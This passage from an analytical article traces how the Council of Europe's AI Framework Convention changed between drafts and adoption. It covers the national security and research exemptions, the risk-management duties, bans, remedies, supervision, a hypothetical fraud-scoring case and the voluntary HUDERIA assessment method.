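In September, the Conference of INGOs, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, challenged the usual defence of an exemption, that governments remain bound by other human rights law. Its *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) pointed out that the European Convention on Human Rights does not bind countries such as the United States, Canada and Japan, which were expected to join the AI treaty. It recommended either leaving national security out of the text or making it a ground for restrictions that are lawful, necessary and proportionate.

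CINGO's point is sound but does not refute the reply. All five non-European signatories are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also protects privacy and the right to a fair trial. Its protection is weaker, however, because no court can give binding judgments under it, and the United States has long maintained that it does not apply abroad, where much intelligence work takes place.

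The national security exemption removes what the treaty adds to existing human rights law. According to the explanatory report, the treaty is not meant to create new human rights. It adds duties to assess the risks of AI systems, oversee them and give people enough information to contest their effects. Other human rights law may require some of this, but seldom in such specific terms. Existing rights still apply to security systems, but a Party may go without most of the treaty's practical benefit for those systems.

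In April 2024 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly considered a report by the Icelandic member Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, who called the security exemption "completely unjustified". She noted that the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention applies to security agencies but allows exceptions, so a treaty can cover their work without ignoring their needs. She also observed that Parties have a duty to report on private companies but no equivalent duty for security, so a Party need not tell the others when it exempts a surveillance system.

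The Assembly adopted these proposals in its opinion of 18 April. According to the Council of Europe's record of the opinion, the Assembly wanted to delete Article 3(4) and replace Article 3(2) with a version of Option C covering both security and defence. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty a month later without either change.

The exemptions were partly a concession to secure American participation, but pressure for them also came from within Europe. According to Babická and Giacomin, the European Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion of systems developed exclusively for security and defence, to match the EU's AI Act.

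### When research comes under the treaty

The revised zero draft did not exclude research. It applied to the design and development of systems "used in a context" that involved human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a prototype that nobody ever used was probably outside its scope anyway.

Article 4(2) of the July draft excluded research and development unless the systems were "tested or otherwise used" in ways that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This was in tension with Article 4(1), which applied the treaty to "development". A company building a product was apparently both covered and excluded, at least until it began testing. The draft also required controlled conditions for testing AI in research and innovation (Article 12) and required Parties to share information about risks that had arisen in research (Article 24).

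In December the negotiators had several proposals on scope. Option A kept the July wording. Option B excluded research unless the systems were "designed, developed, used or decommissioned" in ways that could cause interference. This exception was so broad that it left little of the exclusion. An alternative to Option B expressly included research in the treaty. Option C had no exclusion but provided that the treaty would not prevent research that complied with domestic law.

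The adopted Article 3(3) returned to the July draft's approach and fixed some of its defects. It excludes research and development only for systems "not yet made available for use", unless "testing or similar activities" have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also expressly preserves the provisions on safe innovation and on sharing information about research risks.

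Babická and Giacomin object that the exclusion prevents an early check on whether a technology respects human rights. This is true of work that never leaves the laboratory, but not of risky trials. A public university that tested face recognition on consenting volunteers would probably be outside the treaty, but it would be inside if it tested the same prototype on passengers in a busy station, because the trial itself could interfere with their privacy. Whether a Party must require testing before release is a separate question that falls under the rules on risk.

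The treaty does not explain what "made available" means, so it is unclear, for instance, whether a system that a developer uses only within its own organisation is still in research. Under the explanatory report, the exclusion is partly temporary, because once systems become available they should in principle comply with the treaty "in regard to their design and development" too. If the university later supplied its system to the police, the government could not disregard a flaw merely because it arose during research.

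## Risk management, bans, remedies and supervision

Article 15, the main article on risk in the Council of Europe's July 2023 draft, obliged governments to create a way of stopping unacceptable uses of AI. It also listed eight requirements, the last of which was that governments require testing of an AI system before its first use, but only "if appropriate". Other articles dealt with remedies, training and supervision. Asterisks marked all these articles as the Chair's proposals, so any later weakening did not reverse anything the states had agreed.

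### From guidance to a duty on the state

The Council of Europe's revised zero draft divided the work on risk between governments and the organisations that build or use AI. Article 24 required governments to give these "providers" and "users" effective guidance on identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks. Article 25's duties on prevention and record-keeping built on this guidance. The guidance also had to require providers and users to record harm, but only from "enhanced" AI systems, a term the draft did not define.

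Article 15 of the July draft replaced this arrangement with a single duty on the state to take measures for the same four steps. A government whose hospitals used software to rank patients, for example, would have had to find out how the ranking could go wrong, judge how serious the errors would be, prevent the errors it could and reduce the harm from the rest. It could have done this itself or required the hospitals to do it. The duty also covered systems from design to decommissioning, whereas the January articles dealt with risks from their application.

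The December draft renumbered Article 15 as Article 16, corrected a cross-reference and put the whole article in brackets, but otherwise left the text unchanged. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023), the Committee had examined the chapter on risk at its December meeting. Yet the article still used the phrase "design, development, use and decommissioning", which the negotiators had replaced in most other articles. They therefore did the substantive rewriting in the third reading, between January and March 2024.

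### What happened to the eight requirements

The table compares the eight requirements with Article 16 of the treaty that the Council of Europe adopted.

| July draft, Article 15(2) | Adopted text, Article 16 |
|---|---|
| (a) Take account of context and intended use, especially risks to human rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment | 2(a): the same, without the environment |
| (b) Take account of the severity, duration and reversibility of harm | 2(b): severity and probability |
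| (c) Integrate the perspective of all relevant stakeholders, including anyone whose rights might be affected | 2(c): consider such perspectives "where appropriate" |
| (d) Require the recording, monitoring and due consideration of harm from a system's use | 2(e): monitor for risks as well as harm. 3: harm "should be documented" and inform risk management |
| (e) Repeat the process from design to decommissioning | 2(d): the same |
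| (f) Require documentation of the process | 2(f): document the risks, the actual and potential impacts, and the approach |
| (g) Require publication, where appropriate, of efforts to deal with risks | No equivalent |
| (h) Require sufficient preventive and mitigating measures, including prior testing if appropriate | 2(g): require testing, where appropriate, before first use and when a system is significantly modified. 3: adopt measures that "seek to ensure" that harm is adequately addressed |

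Probability is not entirely new in (b), since Article 2 of the July draft already told governments to consider the "severity and probability" of harm, and Article 15 referred back to Article 2. The main change in (b) is the loss of duration and reversibility. The Council of Europe's explanatory report partly makes up for this by describing both as very important and stating that risk management should take them into account. It also allows assessments to consider the environment and a system's expected benefits to society.

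The most serious loss is publication, because without it outsiders may be unable to check whether an agency has acted on a risk it found. The explanatory report mentions only that documentation "may include public reporting of adverse impacts". The duty to act on risks is also looser, because "sufficient" measures have been replaced by ones that "seek to ensure" an adequate response. A government can now argue that it tried, although Article 16(1) still requires it to have measures to prevent and mitigate risks.

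The adopted text is stronger on checks after a system is in use. Software that passed its tests may behave differently after its developer retrains it, and the July draft did not expressly require a second test. The adopted text also requires a record of a system's potential impacts. According to the explanatory report, testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system.

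Training was weakened more than any of the eight requirements. The January draft required governments to "ensure" that supervisory authorities, providers and users received it. The July draft required them to take "appropriate measures", particularly training, so that those responsible for AI systems could apply the risk methodology. The December draft had no separate article on training, and the adopted Article 20 calls on governments only to "encourage and promote" digital skills, including expert skills for people who manage AI risks.

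### From a power to ban to an assessment

None of the four texts names a use of AI that governments must ban. They differ in what a government has to do to make a ban possible.

The revised zero draft required each Party to "provide for the possibility" of a ban or a moratorium (a temporary halt) where the competent national authority considered it appropriate and necessary. Each Party's law would have had to give that authority the power, but the authority could have chosen never to use it.

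The July draft required each Party to "put in place mechanisms" for a moratorium, a ban or "other appropriate measures" against uses of AI considered incompatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each Party would have needed a working procedure, such as one that let a regulator examine evidence and order a halt, although a procedure for lesser measures alone would have been enough.

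Under the adopted Article 16(4), a Party must only "assess the need" for such measures. It can comply by reviewing the matter and concluding that no ban is necessary, even if its law provides no means of imposing one. Oddly, the duty arises only once a government has answered the harder question and decided that a use is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The explanatory report confirms that each Party decides for itself both whether a use is incompatible and what to do about it.

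A government that concluded its own software was incompatible with human rights could still hardly go on using it, because Article 4 requires measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with human rights obligations. The treaty's weaker verb matters more before a government reaches that conclusion. Under the July draft, critics of a system could have insisted on a procedure for stopping it, whereas under the treaty the government can tell them that it sees no incompatibility and so has nothing to assess.

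The explanatory report advises governments to reserve bans for unacceptable risks and to consider first whether they can reduce the risk in some other way. It also recommends public consultation, and regular review so that a government can lift a ban that is no longer needed.

### What an affected person could demand

Article 20 of the revised zero draft contained a right to human review of any decision affecting human rights that an AI system made or "substantially" informed. The July draft replaced this with "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" in accordance with the applicable law, which left open whether a person would review the case. Both drafts also gave people the right to know that they were dealing with a machine and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human.

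In its *Comments of the CDDG on the consolidated working draft* (2023), dated 19 September, the Council of Europe's European Committee on Democracy and Governance (CDDG) discussed the articles on scope and democracy, but not the article on risk. The committee welcomed the scope article but wanted a clear definition of "public authority" and separate articles on democracy and the rule of law. It also wanted anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision to have "a route to appeal to a human".

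The CDDG's proposed article on the rule of law would have barred officials from defending a decision solely by citing an AI system's results. Without this rule, a benefits office could answer a complaint by pointing to a high risk score, without having to explain whether the score was right. A bracketed paragraph added a right of appeal to an independent and impartial tribunal.

The treaty does not expressly include any of these safeguards. The Council of Europe's December draft referred to "the importance of human review", with oversight as an alternative, but the adopted text mentions neither in its article on procedural safeguards. The explanatory report gives human review as an example of what effective guarantees should include. The December draft had already omitted the option of dealing with a human. The right to know that one is dealing with a machine became a duty to "seek to ensure"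 notification "as appropriate for the context". According to the explanatory report, this duty would cover chatbots on government websites, but not police operations that notification would defeat.

The adopted text also limits who can rely on these provisions. The procedural guarantees apply only where a system "significantly impacts" the enjoyment of human rights, and the duty to document systems for affected people has a similar threshold. Each government decides whether a system meets these thresholds. But the guarantees no longer require a decision, so they could cover a surveillance system that intrudes on people's privacy without deciding anything about them.

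The July draft required effective remedies but didn't mention complaints. Article 14 of the treaty clearly improves on this by requiring an effective way to complain to the competent authorities, which first appeared, in brackets, in the December draft. The treaty also requires remedies to be accessible as well as effective, and covers violations from any stage of a system's lifecycle, not only its use. However, it requires remedies only to the extent that a Party's international obligations already do, and in a way consistent with the Party's legal system.

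### Who supervises

In the January draft, the national supervisory authorities' main task was to oversee risk assessments. Article 25 of the July draft extended supervision to all the treaty's obligations and required supervisors to be independent and impartial, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. The article changed little after that, and the adopted version, Article 26, keeps these requirements.

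Governments can assign supervision to existing bodies, such as data protection authorities. According to the explanatory report, a supervisor may be part of a government body if it is sufficiently distant from those it oversees. The December draft had a bracketed article on protecting whistleblowers, who could have told supervisors about problems hidden inside an agency, but the negotiators left it out of the treaty.

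### A city's fraud score under two texts

Suppose a city uses software to score each housing benefit recipient's risk of fraud. The city automatically suspends payments to those with the highest scores while investigators look into their cases. The software was trained on past investigations, which concentrated on a few poor districts, so it wrongly flags many honest tenants there. One of them loses her payments for two months, falls behind on her rent and is evicted. The city is a public authority, so the treaty applies in full.

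The July draft would have required the government to ensure that somebody assessed the software with the tenants' perspective in mind. The assessment would have had to consider whether any harm could be reversed, which matters here because the tenant probably can't get her home back even if the city repays the money. The city would have had to record wrongful suspensions, take sufficient measures to prevent more of them and, where appropriate, publish what it was doing. The country would also have needed a mechanism for dealing with the software if it proved incompatible with human rights.

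Under the treaty, the government must still ensure that the software's risks are assessed and monitored. An eviction would count as severe harm on any sensible reading. Adding data on electricity use to the scores later would probably be a significant modification and require new tests. But the treaty does not require the city to publish its efforts or the country to have a mechanism for halting the system.

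Both texts require that the tenant get enough information to contest the suspension, but the city has to give it to her only "where appropriate and applicable". It might refuse on the grounds that fraudsters would learn to evade the software. If she finds out about the score, the treaty gives her an authority to complain to, but it lets her challenge the use of the software itself only "where relevant and appropriate", a condition the July draft didn't have. The negotiators dropped the option of dealing with a human. It would have helped her if the city had answered her calls with a chatbot, but it wouldn't have helped her contest the score, because it applied only to conversations with the city, not to its decisions.

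According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly made the related criticism in April 2024 that the text could have been clearer about governments' duty to tell citizens when administrative processes that lead to binding decisions use AI.

### The case for flexibility

The explanatory report defends the looser wording by arguing that governments are best placed to choose rules that suit their own legal, economic and technological circumstances. A government may sort AI systems into risk categories by law, leave the assessment to the organisations that run them, or do both. It may require detailed assessments only for certain kinds of system, and may consider how much paperwork private firms can handle.

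This is a good argument for leaving the method open. A small firm that sells scheduling software should not have to produce the same documentation as a ministry that scores benefit claimants. A single procedure for both would waste effort or miss serious risks.

It is less convincing as a reason for the deletions, because the July draft was already flexible. The draft required publication only "where appropriate", so a government could have withheld details that would help criminals. It allowed "other appropriate measures" in place of a ban, and Article 2 called for "graduated and differentiated" measures. The explanatory report describes the purpose of the risk article as a "uniform approach", which is hard to achieve when each government chooses its own method and decides which effects are significant.

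### HUDERIA, the optional method

The Committee did write a common method for assessing risks, but it is voluntary. It adopted the method, known as HUDERIA, on 28 November 2024, on the basis of an original proposal from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) has four elements:

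- **Context-based risk analysis (COBRA)** collects information about a system, its design and the setting in which it will operate. It includes an early check on whether AI is an appropriate solution at all, and ends by deciding how much further assessment the system needs.
- **Stakeholder engagement** brings in the people whom the system may affect, to test the assessors' assumptions about harm.
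- **Risk and impact assessment** examines in more detail the possible effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
- **The mitigation plan** sets out how to reduce the harm, give people access to remedies and review the system over time.

In the city's case, the first element would probably have exposed the problem with the fraud scores, because it covers known legacies of bias or discrimination. Under HUDERIA, severity also includes the reversibility of the harm, along with its scale and scope, which restores a factor that the treaty's text omits. But the tenant could not rely on HUDERIA in court to show what "severity" means in the treaty because, according to its own text, it has no legal effect and is not intended as an aid to interpreting the treaty. Governments may use all or part of HUDERIA, or another method, as long as they meet the treaty's requirements on risk.

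The practical materials are still incomplete. The materials for COBRA came first, and the Committee of Ministers' deputies considered them on 25 February 2026. The formal decision, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), records that the deputies "took note" of them, but the Council of Europe's news item, also titled *HUDERIA Model* (2026), describes them as approved. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026) reports that experts and practitioners had discussed an online tool and a study of what private companies need earlier that month.

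A new committee on digital technologies, the CDNET, has since taken over the work, according to the Council of Europe's *CDNET holds its first plenary meeting in Strasbourg* (2026). The Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* lists working groups in June 2026 on guidelines for buying AI systems and on making HUDERIA compatible with other methods. The buying guidelines could be especially useful to cities, which often buy such software and could demand evidence of testing before signing a contract.
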